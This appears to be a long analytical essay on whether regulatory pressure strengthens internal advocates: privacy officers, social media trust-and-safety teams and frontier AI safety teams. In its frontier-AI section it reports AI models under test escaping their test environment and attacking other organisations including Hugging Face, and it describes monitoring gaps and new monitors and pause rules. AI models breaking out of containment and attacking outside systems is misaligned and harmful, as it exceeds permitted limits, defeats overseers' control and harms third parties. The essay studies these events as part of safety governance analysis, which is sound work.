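Executives could not look up what the FTC would punish next, so they relied on privacy officers to make a good guess. One officer's bosses asked for a "wonderful privacy program" and added, "you tell us what that means". Officers followed the FTC's cases and statements, talked to campaigners, and exchanged information with their counterparts at other companies. One officer had 20 full-time privacy staff and directed another 300 people in the company's business units.

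Suppose a company is considering ten new uses of customer data, each worth $1 million, and the FTC will punish one of them, costing the company $20 million. If a published rule specifies the forbidden use, the company drops it and makes $9 million without needing an expert. If the rule only bans "unfair" uses, going ahead with all ten would lose the company $10 million, so it does better to drop them all and make nothing. A privacy officer who can narrow the danger to two uses lets the company keep the other eight, and is worth up to $8 million. But if the FTC never acts, the company can make $10 million from all ten uses and the officer is worth nothing.

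This may explain why Smith found neglect under equally vague law, since the FTC had not yet begun to act on online privacy. The growth of the internet probably mattered too, because it gave companies far more data to misuse, and the interviews cannot separate the two explanations.

Bamberger and Mulligan gave the privacy scholar Daniel Solove another example. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese government information that identified the dissident journalist Shi Tao, and the government imprisoned him. Yahoo's leaders faced lawsuits and a hostile hearing in Congress. Several years later, the company fought the National Security Agency in a secret court over demands for customer data. The law had not changed, but Yahoo had given its privacy staff more power and resources. This fits the idea that outside pressure strengthens internal advocates, although executives whom Congress had publicly humiliated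 might have resisted the agency even without a stronger privacy staff.

### Germany and its neighbours

Bamberger and Mulligan found that privacy officers were most influential in the United States and Germany, which surprised them because German privacy law is far more comprehensive than American law. German companies with more than nine employees working on automated processing of personal data had to appoint a data protection officer, who reported directly to the head of the company. The company had to give the officer a budget and could not punish the officer for unwelcome advice.

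The duty to appoint a privacy officer had existed for decades, but regulators seldom enforced it and most officers had little influence. One interviewee guessed that more than half of companies had no officer, and put the likely fine at about €10,000, adding "who cares?" Officers told Bamberger and Mulligan that their influence grew only in recent years, after several scandals and a new law on reporting breaches, while the rules governing their position stayed the same. The older law already protected their jobs, and the publicity gave executives a reason to listen to them.

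German privacy officers also had allies inside their companies. Works councils, which represent employees, have a legal say over how an employer monitors staff. When a breach became public, the councils wanted to know whether it affected employees' data, and labour representatives on the company's board could raise it there.

French and Spanish companies faced more detailed duties to register databases and document how they used personal data. The regulator decided what privacy required, and privacy officers mostly made sure that their companies followed the regulator's instructions. These officers had less contact with product designers, and in France they held more junior posts. British privacy officers also came from lower levels of management. Spanish consumer groups used breaches against companies, but officers said they did so mainly to win fines, which companies came to see as unavoidable.

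Bamberger and Mulligan concluded that detailed duties can crowd out judgement. If a company must register every database, its privacy staff spend their time on registration, and completing the forms becomes the goal. The forms may also leave out the risks of technology that appeared later. In an earlier article, *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, they warned American reformers against new consent rules that would take away regulators' flexibility. They were equally doubtful about copying the German post, and argued in *The Modern Privacy Function* that a legal duty to appoint a privacy officer is unlikely to be enough on its own.

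Five countries are too few to establish that vague law was the cause, because they differ in so many other ways. Germany is also an imperfect example of vague law, because its law leaves companies more to interpret than French or Spanish law but is much more detailed than the ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices that the FTC enforces. Some of the similarity between American and German companies also came from copying. German officers said they had modelled their role on that of their American counterparts, whose methods they learned about through professional associations such as the IAPP.

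### Paperwork and product design

A chief privacy officer can have the board's attention but little effect on what the company builds. Waldman looked for that effect by talking to the people who design products. His 2018 article draws on interviews with 40 technologists and lawyers, including current or former employees of companies such as Google, Facebook and Uber.

The officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed talked about keeping customers' trust, but many of the engineers Waldman interviewed thought privacy meant encrypting data or telling users what the company would do with it. Eleven interviewees remembered privacy coming up only when they joined the company, in one case in a five-minute video. Several had never met anyone from the privacy team, and they settled privacy questions themselves as they worked. Lawyers at outside firms were not much closer to the design process. One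 said that she wrote privacy policies for the FTC because "they are the only people who read them".

Google had a large privacy team, which it set up in 2010 after several privacy failures. The team was supposed to work alongside product designers, but former employees told Waldman that it mostly checked whether outsiders could hack a finished design. One remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead".

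Waldman found many of his interviewees through other interviewees and does not claim that they represent the whole industry. Engineers may also not know about decisions that a privacy team made before a project reached them. Still, the engineers' accounts are a useful check on those of senior officers, who have more reason to believe that people follow their policies.

Waldman goes further in a 2020 article, arguing that vague law can weaken protection. When a statute is unclear, companies' compliance staff decide what it means, and they tend to prefer a meaning that suits their employer. Courts and regulators may then accept the staff's training courses, audits and records of decisions as proof that the company has obeyed the law. This is the symbolic compliance that sociologists found in American employment law. Waldman does not think detailed rules solve the problem, because many only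 require a procedure, and software can generate records showing that a company followed it.

In the earlier example, suppose the FTC would accept a training course and a written policy as proof of fairness, and that these cost $500,000. The company could then go ahead with all ten uses of its customers' data and make $9.5 million, compared with $8 million if it followed an officer's instruction to drop two. It would therefore prefer an officer who is good at producing documents.

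Vague law gives the officer discretion on either account. How the officer uses it probably depends on whether the regulator can examine the product as well as the documents. Waldman's 2018 article offers some support, since he found that companies that had faced strong regulatory intervention were better at building privacy into their designs. Google is a partial exception. The FTC brought a case against it in 2011 over its social network Buzz, yet former employees still described a privacy team that ticked boxes.

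Independence can also conflict with access. One privacy officer in Mulligan and Bamberger's study of American federal agencies said that "you can't get in the tent if you are totally independent". Engineers are more likely to bring a problem to a colleague they trust than to someone whose job is to stop them, but a colleague who depends on their goodwill may find it harder to object. Mulligan and Bamberger recommend both a senior officer to argue about strategy and privacy-trained staff inside each business unit.

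### The role since 2018

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, spread the German approach across Europe by requiring many organisations to appoint a data protection officer. It also allows fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue, which are much harder to ignore than a fine of €10,000. Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove of an estimate that Europe would need 20,000 new officers within three years, though the number of jobs is little guide to the officers' standing. Waldman counts the GDPR among the laws that companies can undermine with paperwork.

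The separate post of chief privacy officer has since disappeared at some large American companies. Bloomberg Law's *Data Privacy Leaders Confront Identity Crisis as AI Takes Hold* (2025) reported that Google no longer had one, that companies were creating fewer senior posts devoted only to privacy, and that pay had stagnated. Other companies have widened the job. Bloomberg Law's *AI Boom Compels Corporate Privacy Chiefs to Reinvent Themselves* (2026) reported that by January 2026 privacy chiefs were taking on children's safety, data security and AI oversight.

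Some people in the profession see this as a promotion. Dinstein and Brown, in *Is the 'privacy pro' role dead?*, report that privacy chiefs with broader duties earn 25% to 30% more than those who handle only privacy. Dinstein is a chief privacy officer and Brown works for a recruitment firm, so both have reasons to be optimistic. They also report that most privacy chiefs now answer to the company's top lawyer, and that the work is moving from telling colleagues "no" to "here's how". They advise officers to show that a privacy programme returns more than it costs. An officer who follows that advice may gain influence over the company's plans but become less willing to oppose a profitable use of data.

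These changes are roughly what the example of the ten uses would predict. As privacy rules became more settled and companies automated some of the work, executives needed less help interpreting the rules. The rules on AI were still unclear, so officers who could interpret them became more valuable. Cost-cutting and fashion could have produced the same pattern. None of these reports measures whether customers' data is now less safe.

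### What a repeat would need

Legislators may not be able to strengthen AI safety teams in the same way just by keeping the law vague and letting companies work out the details. Smith's seven companies had vague law and did almost nothing. Bamberger and Mulligan doubt that companies will pursue aims that conflict with profit unless campaign groups are strong or litigation is a plausible risk. In the United States, vagueness helped once the FTC could bring cases and had begun to do so.

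Like American employment law, the FTC's power was already in force, so the experience of privacy officers is only indirect evidence about the threat of a new law. A warning about an AI bill loses its force if the bill fails, but the FTC's power over unfair practices continues to apply to each new product a company releases. A privacy officer's warning carries less weight if the agency's leaders lose interest in privacy or it lacks the staff to investigate.

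Breach-notification laws may be the hardest part to copy for AI. A data breach is a definite event, and the company has to tell the people affected. If an AI company skips a test for dangerous capabilities, there may be no victims to notify and no sign that anything happened. A similar law for AI would have to cover skipped tests and near misses as well as accidents. Otherwise, the public would learn that a safety team was weak only after someone had been hurt.

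## Trust-and-safety teams at social media companies

Failures of safety work are easier to see at a social media company, because users come across the threats and fraud that the company misses. The industry calls this work trust and safety. Trust-and-safety staff decide which posts to remove, which accounts to restrict and when a case needs a human responder, according to *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026). Shulruff and Menking (2026) point out in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* that most of these staff do not review individual posts. Others write the rules, investigate abuse, support victims and look for flaws in new products.

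### How the teams grew

In early 2009, Del Harvey was one of two people at Twitter working on abuse, according to Danielle Citron, a law professor whom Harvey asked for advice. Citron's account appears in a discussion, *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future* (Jackson, 2025). Twitter had little legal reason to do this work because platforms were protected from liability. Citron says the work received serious funding around 2014, after harassment of women in gaming and the leak of celebrities' private photos had made headlines and advertisers had objected to seeing their ads beside rape threats. She would like to credit the arguments she and other campaigners made, but thinks market pressure mattered more.

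Legislators became involved after the 2016 American election. A Russian propaganda operation had used Facebook's Pages to reach more than 100 million Americans, and in autumn 2017 Facebook told the Senate that it would double its safety and security staff to 20,000 by the end of 2018. From January 2018, a German law allowed fines of up to €50 million for large platforms that systematically failed to remove plainly illegal posts. In July 2020, more than 1,000 advertisers paused their spending on Facebook over hate speech. By 2021, Facebook said it had 40,000 people working on safety and security and had spent more than $13 billion in this area since 2016. TikTok's chief executive later pledged under oath to spend more than $2 billion on trust and safety, according to *TikTok Slashes Trust And Safety Team* (Ascott, 2025). Companies chose what to include in these totals, which are weak evidence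 of whether the staff could stop a product.

Jeff Allen, a data scientist at Facebook from 2016 to 2019, recalls the company telling every product team to set up its own "integrity" team. In Jackson's discussion, Allen says that a few employees had usually been warning about a problem for a year before a scandal got executives to listen. This resembles the last of the four channels of influence, in which an advocate points to consequences outside the firm. Allen now works for a nonprofit whose members do integrity work, so he has some reason to credit them with foresight. But Harvey, too, was looking for ways to persuade Twitter's leaders years before the headlines of 2014.

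### What staff said about their influence

Shulruff and Menking interviewed 47 current and former trust-and-safety professionals between June 2023 and July 2024. Many said that colleagues saw their teams as a cost or an obstacle to new products. Interviewees felt responsible for preventing serious harm but had limited freedom to decide how. Staff in regional offices were even further from the decisions. One interviewee said that even when colleagues in Asia worked late, they shared only three or four working hours with the United States, where most senior leaders were. *Trust and Safety*, another interview study, also found that staff lacked the visibility, resources and authority to do the job properly.

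Moran and colleagues interviewed 20 trust-and-safety professionals for *The End of Trust and Safety?* (2025), a study of the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. One of them, quoted in Jackson's *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety* (2025), suspected that companies were testing "how little moderation they can do" around elections. Others still argued that their work made money, because Coca-Cola would not advertise next to a white supremacist post. American diversity specialists used a similar business argument to survive weak enforcement in the 1980s, but it has been less convincing for trust and safety. Jackson notes that some advertisers seem to have returned to X, formerly Twitter, and that Meta's share price reached a record after the company relaxed its hate speech rules.

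These studies may miss some of the people with the worst experiences. All but two of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees, for example, still worked in the technology industry. Frustrated staff may also remember their defeats better than their victories. Jackson, who investigated social media companies for the congressional committee on the Capitol attack of 6 January 2021, thinks Facebook's teams did win changes to its algorithms and design between 2018 and 2020.

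Even in those years, executives could reject a measure that worked. Citron describes Facebook researchers who found that users behaved better when the company told them what they had done wrong. Facebook's leaders replied that this was too expensive. Waldman, in the same discussion, adds that a company can create any team it likes and then give it no access to the people who make decisions.

### The retreat

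Facebook began to cut back some of this work before the big layoffs. According to Allen, the company reorganised its civic integrity team in early 2021 and told about half the members to find other work at the company.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and started cutting jobs in November. The company later told Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, that it had cut its trust-and-safety staff by a third, its safety engineers by 80% and the moderators it employed directly by more than half, according to the regulator's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*. Social media companies had cut hundreds of moderation jobs by February 2023, as part of a wider wave of cuts covered in Recruiting News Network's *Tech layoffs shrink 'trust and safety' teams* (2023). Meta dismissed 25% of its whole workforce in 2022 and 2023, according to a Reuters investigation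 quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*.

In January 2025 Meta relaxed its hate speech rules and ended its American fact-checking programme. It also moved towards using AI instead of staff to review the risks of new features, which an NPR report carried by WYSU (2025) called a dismantling of guardrails. TikTok cut its trust-and-safety staff in February 2025 and again in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026).

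Most of the changes in 2026 involve automation. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that language models took over about half of Meta's human review requests in 2025, and that the company planned to pass 90% for some kinds of content by the end of 2026. Employees told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" remained, some having lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Meta replied that its new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

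If Meta's figures are right, moderation could improve with far fewer reviewers. But software that removes posts can't replace staff who urge executives to postpone a launch. Losing ten people who write policy or test products may therefore reduce safety staff's influence inside a company more than losing a thousand reviewers.

### Why companies cut

The idea that companies cut safety teams because they had less to fear from outsiders does not fit the timing well. Facebook reorganised its civic integrity team around the time of the Capitol attack, when it faced fierce criticism. Legal pressure abroad later increased, and Anchor Change's *The State of Online Safety in Social Media* (2025) describes scrutiny rising sharply that year under European, British and Indian rules. Outside pressure as a whole did not weaken, although American pressure for more moderation did.

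General layoffs explain much of the reduction in trust-and-safety staff in 2022 and 2023. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) reports that technology companies worldwide cut more than 660,000 jobs after April 2022. If trust-and-safety teams lost the same share of staff as other teams, their cuts need no separate explanation. Allen saw little evidence that they lost more, except for Meta's partnership teams and its user researchers, who asked people about their bad experiences on the platform. But one of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said that layoffs reached every department and that trust and safety was "usually really gutted". Neither Allen nor the interviewee had figures for the whole industry.

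General layoffs are a weaker explanation for the moderation cuts at Meta in 2026. The company cut about 10% of its workforce that spring, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026), a much smaller share than some moderation teams said they lost. The Financial Times expected automation to save Meta billions of dollars a year, although Meta says its aim is better quality. Such savings would give a company reason to automate moderation in almost any political climate.

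The change of owner clearly mattered at Twitter, but perhaps less for the size of its safety staff than for its moderation rules. Elon Musk told the BBC in 2023 that he had cut the company by around four-fifths, from just under 8,000 employees to about 1,500. The trust-and-safety staff shrank by only a third, although the two counts may include different kinds of worker, and safety engineers left at about the same rate as everyone else. Musk's hostility to moderation shows more clearly in changes such as restoring suspended accounts. New ownership also cannot explain what happened at Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg has run throughout.

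The remaining explanation is that political pressure changed direction. It fits Meta's policy change of January 2025 best, which Meta announced two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. Trump had written that Zuckerberg could spend life in prison, and when a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to such threats, Trump answered "probably". Zuckerberg, who called the election a "cultural tipping point", may also have welcomed the chance to make a change he already wanted. The explanation fits 2022 less well, because Twitter and Meta began their mass layoffs two months before Republicans took over the House of Representatives and its power to issue subpoenas.

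Citron and Waldman argue against treating politics as the main cause, because they think the companies were already narrowing the job of trust and safety. Jackson replies that nobody can explain what happened after January 2025 without the earlier campaign against moderation, and Waldman agrees. General layoffs and Musk probably account for most of the first wave of cuts, politics for Meta's change of policy, and automation for much of what followed.

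### Threats against internal advocates

Officials can threaten a company because it employs staff who argue for caution or because it takes their advice. A strong threat of this kind weakens the influence of those staff.

Suppose a trust-and-safety team costs $50 million a year and cuts the company's expected losses from new laws and departing advertisers by $80 million, a net gain of $30 million. Then a second group of officials threatens to investigate companies that have such teams, which adds an expected cost of $40 million for the company if it keeps the team. Keeping the team now loses $10 million, so the company closes it. The company faces more threats in total, so a researcher who only counted hearings and bills would expect the team to grow.

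The two kinds of threat coexisted for years. While Facebook was building its integrity teams, the former Republican senator Jon Kyl was auditing it for bias against conservatives. Later, opponents of moderation became able to do more damage than its supporters. Jackson describes a campaign of lawsuits, congressional inquiries and threats, led by figures such as Musk and Representative Jim Jordan. Executives who argued for more action on misinformation faced legal and even physical risk, while those who preferred to leave posts alone gained power. People who believe platforms removed too much lawful speech would call this accountability. Jackson finds little evidence of the bias they alleged, but the effect on the teams is the same whoever was right.

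Such a campaign turns an advocate's usual advantages into liabilities. A written warning that might have protected the company in court can be used at a hearing as proof of censorship. Staff with the right to approve or block a product become obvious targets. In a 2020 call with Trump, Zuckerberg said he had "a staff problem", meaning employees who wanted Facebook to act on one of Trump's posts.

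Governments can also threaten the advocates themselves. In December 2025 the State Department told consular officers to check whether applicants for H-1B visas, which skilled foreigners use to work in the United States, had worked in content moderation, fact-checking or online safety. Officers were to refuse applicants they judged complicit in censoring protected speech. Later that month the department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed Europe's online safety law, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

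A company can set money aside for a fine, but it does not decide who gets a visa. The visa restrictions give a foreign engineer who can choose between an advertising team and a moderation team a reason to choose advertising, even if the employer badly wants a strong safety team. They could therefore reduce the number of safety advocates inside companies without changing any company's policy. They may also keep existing staff quiet. Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025) found no leader in the field who had resigned over the policy reversals and said so publicly, although a poor job market might also explain that.

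Other governments used similar methods earlier. Allen recalls India threatening to arrest Facebook's employees there. Turkey's president threatened to shut down platforms that would not remove his opponents. Twitter had just dismissed the people who might have negotiated a better outcome, and it complied.

### The European Union's code and law

In 2018 the European Commission asked platforms to write a Code of Practice on Disinformation, and warned that it might propose regulation if the results were unsatisfactory. Facebook, Google and Twitter were among the first to sign. A stronger version followed in June 2022 with 34 signatories, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) became law that autumn. The DSA requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the European Union to assess and reduce the risks they create for society, or face fines of up to 6% of global revenue. Signing a code is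 one way for a platform to show that it is reducing those risks. In February 2025 the Commission recognised the disinformation code under the DSA, with effect from July. Signing remained voluntary, but breaking a commitment could now count against a company in an investigation.

Twitter withdrew from the code in May 2023, but the DSA's own duties applied to it from that August anyway. Google stayed but dropped its fact-checking commitments shortly before the code gained its new status. The prospect of enforcement seems to have made companies more careful about what they promised, much as the hint of compulsion brought opponents into the talks on Europe's container standard.

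The DSA also gives some internal staff formal standing by requiring very large platforms to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations, with adequate resources and access to top management. But the law sets no minimum number of moderators, and companies have kept cutting moderation jobs. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that by August 2026 TikTok and Meta were dismissing hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain while relying more on AI and moving some of the work elsewhere. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that in November moderators whom TikTok had dismissed were fighting the decision. The companies might have cut more without the DSA, but testing that would require comparable staffing figures for Europe and the United States over the same years.

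The law may have changed trust-and-safety work more than it changed the number of people doing it. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* argues that the DSA, along with conservative pressure in America, helped end a period in which companies framed moderation around human rights. *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (Citron and Waldman, 2026) argues that paperwork has replaced collaboration on safer products. Jackson asks why legal compliance should be the most that companies do instead of the least. Waldman answers that lawyers, product managers and engineers each reinterpret a legal duty as it passes through the company, and that a single compliance department may end up doing work that product designers used to share.

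Many people who have worked in trust and safety still want more regulation of social media. In a survey of members of Allen's organisation, the Integrity Institute, 84% favoured it. People who join such a group probably support regulation more than most of their colleagues do. Allen also stressed that the type of policy matters a great deal.

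## Safety teams at frontier AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI companies allow a more direct test of whether regulatory threats strengthen internal advocates, because the chance of a new American law rose, fell and rose again within about three years. If threats strengthen them, safety staff should have had more standing in 2023 and 2024, less in 2025 and more again from the middle of 2026.

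### Signs of standing

Outsiders can gauge a safety team's influence by its headcount, its share of the company's computing power, the releases the company delays on safety grounds, the warnings executives act on, and the number of safety staff who leave, though all of these can mislead.

If a team grows from 30 people to 45 while the company triples in size, the team's share of the staff halves. A company could also set up the internal monitoring team promised in September's White House accord without giving it the power to stop anything. Computing power is probably a better measure of a safety team's influence, because safety researchers need it for experiments and compete with every other team for it. But companies seldom publish how they divide it.

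A delayed release is evidence of safety staff's influence only if they contributed to the delay. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of its GPT-5.6 model because government officials were worried about its capabilities. This delay shows the power of the officials rather than that of the safety team.

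Ignored warnings are easier to find than heeded ones, because reporters usually have nothing to write about when executives listen and engineers fix the problem. Departures are also hard to interpret, since a researcher may resign because nobody listens or because a competitor offers more money.

### OpenAI's teams and the regulatory calendar

| Date | Regulation | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Governments discuss rules for powerful models | OpenAI announces its Superalignment team |
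| November 2023 | Biden's executive order is a few weeks old | Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team |
| May 2024 | S.B. 1047 passes the California Senate | OpenAI dissolves Superalignment |
| October 2024 | Newsom has just vetoed S.B. 1047 | OpenAI disbands its AGI Readiness team |
| February 2026 | S.B. 53 is in force, but the White House opposes state AI laws | OpenAI disbands its Mission Alignment team |
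| August 2026 | Members of Congress and state officials react to attacks by AI models | OpenAI pauses some training and gives safety staff a role in stopping tests |
| Around 1 October 2026 | Senate talks have just stalled | OpenAI fires three safety staff |

OpenAI's Superalignment team was meant to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, to use over four years. Because this was a fixed amount, the team's share would fall to 4% if the company's total computing power grew fivefold.

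The team lasted less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that both leaders left and that OpenAI spread the team's work across the company. Leike then criticised OpenAI for underinvesting in that work, and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied that they were willing to delay releases if models were not yet safe enough.

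Regulatory pressure was high when OpenAI dissolved the team. Within a week, the California Senate passed S.B. 1047, European governments gave final approval to the AI Act, and OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments. The timing suggests that the threat of regulation does not reliably protect safety teams. A company can sign a pledge without a strong safety team, so OpenAI's executives may not have seen a contradiction between signing the commitments and dissolving the team.

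However, the team also had a leader, Sutskever, who had lost a power struggle. He voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but Altman returned within days. Three board members who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, then lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024). The team might have closed regardless of events in California.

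The same article gives the best available evidence on headcount. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained that August, as S.B. 1047 neared its final vote. He also said that the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what researchers could publish about AGI's risks. This is one critic's account, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. But it fits the objection that a regulatory threat strengthens the staff executives trust to deal with it, who may be lobbyists rather than safety staff.

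OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from its models, kept changing leaders. In July 2024 the company moved its head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning, days before senators wrote to Altman about safety. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that Mądry's successor later left the role too.

One change in 2024 does support the hypothesis. In September, while S.B. 1047 awaited Newsom's decision, OpenAI gave a board committee the authority to delay a release over safety concerns. But this also followed months of resignations and bad press, and the authority went to the committee rather than to the staff who test the models.

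The AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AGI. OpenAI disbanded it less than a month after the veto, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left to do policy research with fewer constraints on publishing. The Mission Alignment team, which mainly explained the company's mission to staff and the public, had only six or seven members when OpenAI reassigned them in February 2026. Closing Mission Alignment probably affected how OpenAI tested its models less than losing Superalignment did.

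Between those two closures, when federal pressure was weak, OpenAI reportedly cut the time for safety testing. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, citing the Financial Times, attributes the cut to OpenAI's wish to stay ahead of rivals. The hypothesis predicts such a cut when federal pressure is weak, but stronger competition would have produced the same result.

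### Other companies under the same threats

Meta and Google DeepMind faced the same prospect of American regulation but reorganised their safety work in opposite ways. In November 2023, soon after President Biden signed his executive order on AI, Meta moved most of its Responsible AI team to generative AI products. Three months later, Google DeepMind created an organisation for AI safety and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend).

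xAI has had a smaller safety effort and therefore less to cut. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a safety report, which researchers at rival companies criticised. The threat of federal law was weak that month, but xAI had not built a large safety team when it was stronger either.

Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning from OpenAI and took up similar work, so counting only OpenAI's departures would exaggerate the decline across the industry. But Anthropic also had setbacks in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned and wrote about how hard it was to let values govern actions. The company also softened an earlier promise to pause development if its models became too dangerous, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

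### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two employees had emailed senior executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests.

Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carried the New York Times account of the company's response. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. The Times had seen the messages, so its account is stronger evidence than most accounts by former staff.

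OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company took every safety report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), he also said that OpenAI had slowed some AI development, and he acknowledged that the company needed to improve its safety work faster.

Two later statements by OpenAI suggest that the employees were right about monitoring. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not monitored every run in which models used tools. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026), the company replayed the attack in October with its new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. Catching a known attack in a replay is easier than catching an unfamiliar problem as it happens, but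 better monitoring would probably have given the company a chance to intervene.

The employees' warning may have come when federal regulation looked unlikely, which would fit the hypothesis. But AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes employees taking security complaints to executives and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed its security programme was working. If the employees are right, executives neglected these warnings both when the threat of regulation was strong and when it was weak.

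Staff who have the power to stop a test may not use it. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by the models, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, does not mention anyone overruling them. They seem to have misjudged the danger, which more influence inside the company would not have prevented.

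### What changed after the attack

OpenAI slowed down considerably for a few weeks. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. One of Reuters' sources said it also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

Safety staff at OpenAI gained a role in stopping dangerous activity. When the new monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This strengthens the safety team's position, because doubt is now a reason to stop. However, the team shares the decision with researchers who may want the run to continue.

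OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the runs it covered. In 2023 the company had promised its Superalignment team a similar percentage, but that was a computing budget for the safety researchers' own experiments, not for monitoring models at work.

The slowdown was limited. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI delayed its Astra model in early August because of its hacking ability, but began releasing it within about a month. Astra was the first model the company had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

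The attack seems a better explanation for OpenAI's first pause than the prospect of a law. OpenAI says it paused some of its models' work immediately after the attack, and Alabama's attorney general did not subpoena the company until late August. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Regulatory pressure was also rising that summer. The government had already restricted Anthropic's models under export controls, and *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, mentions efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Fear of what officials might do next may have made the pause longer.

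### Employees who asked for outside pressure

Many AI employees evidently believe that their companies need outside pressure. In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter asking for protection from retaliation, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. California's S.B. 53 later gave some AI employees legal protection.

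That September, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Newsom to sign S.B. 1047. Signatories who worked at OpenAI were publicly disagreeing with its management, which opposed the bill. Safety researchers would have less need for such a law if they could already stop dangerous releases themselves.

Campaigners often argue that outside pressure gives cautious employees leverage. Suppose a three-week delay would cost a company $60 million if its competitors did not wait, but only $10 million if they had to wait too. A safety researcher shows that the delay would save the company $30 million in expected losses from accidents. The researcher would lose the argument if the company had to wait alone, but win it if every company had to wait. A binding rule would therefore help the researcher even if no executive's opinion changed. The threat of a rule would help less, because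 competitors could still release their models. A company can try to create some of this pressure for itself, and Anthropic has described its safety policy as an internal forcing device.

Executives have made a similar argument. After the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to create ways of slowing AI development if necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Executives this senior can get their own companies to listen without a law, but they may need one to stop competitors from taking advantage if their companies slow down.

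Jacob Coxon described the same problem when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic but was not on a safety team. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". Two current team leaders at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his account, and one of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. If so, convincing executives of the danger would not be enough to make the company slow down.

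Two team leaders wrote this under their own names, which suggests that Anthropic's staff had some freedom to object. But that freedom is only one part of standing, and neither leader claimed that objections had changed what the company built.

Coxon's resignation also shows that employees can create a regulatory threat as well as gain from one. Lawmakers called for new rules within days, and The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with uniting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind one bill. A researcher who noticed safety staff speaking out while regulation looked likely could easily mistake which caused the other.

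Governments can also press companies to be less careful. In early 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging limits on military uses of AI. They alleged that officials were trying to make AI companies abandon ethical limits, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Such pressure weakens the employees who argue for restraint, as with social media moderation.

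### Dismissals and the cost of speaking up

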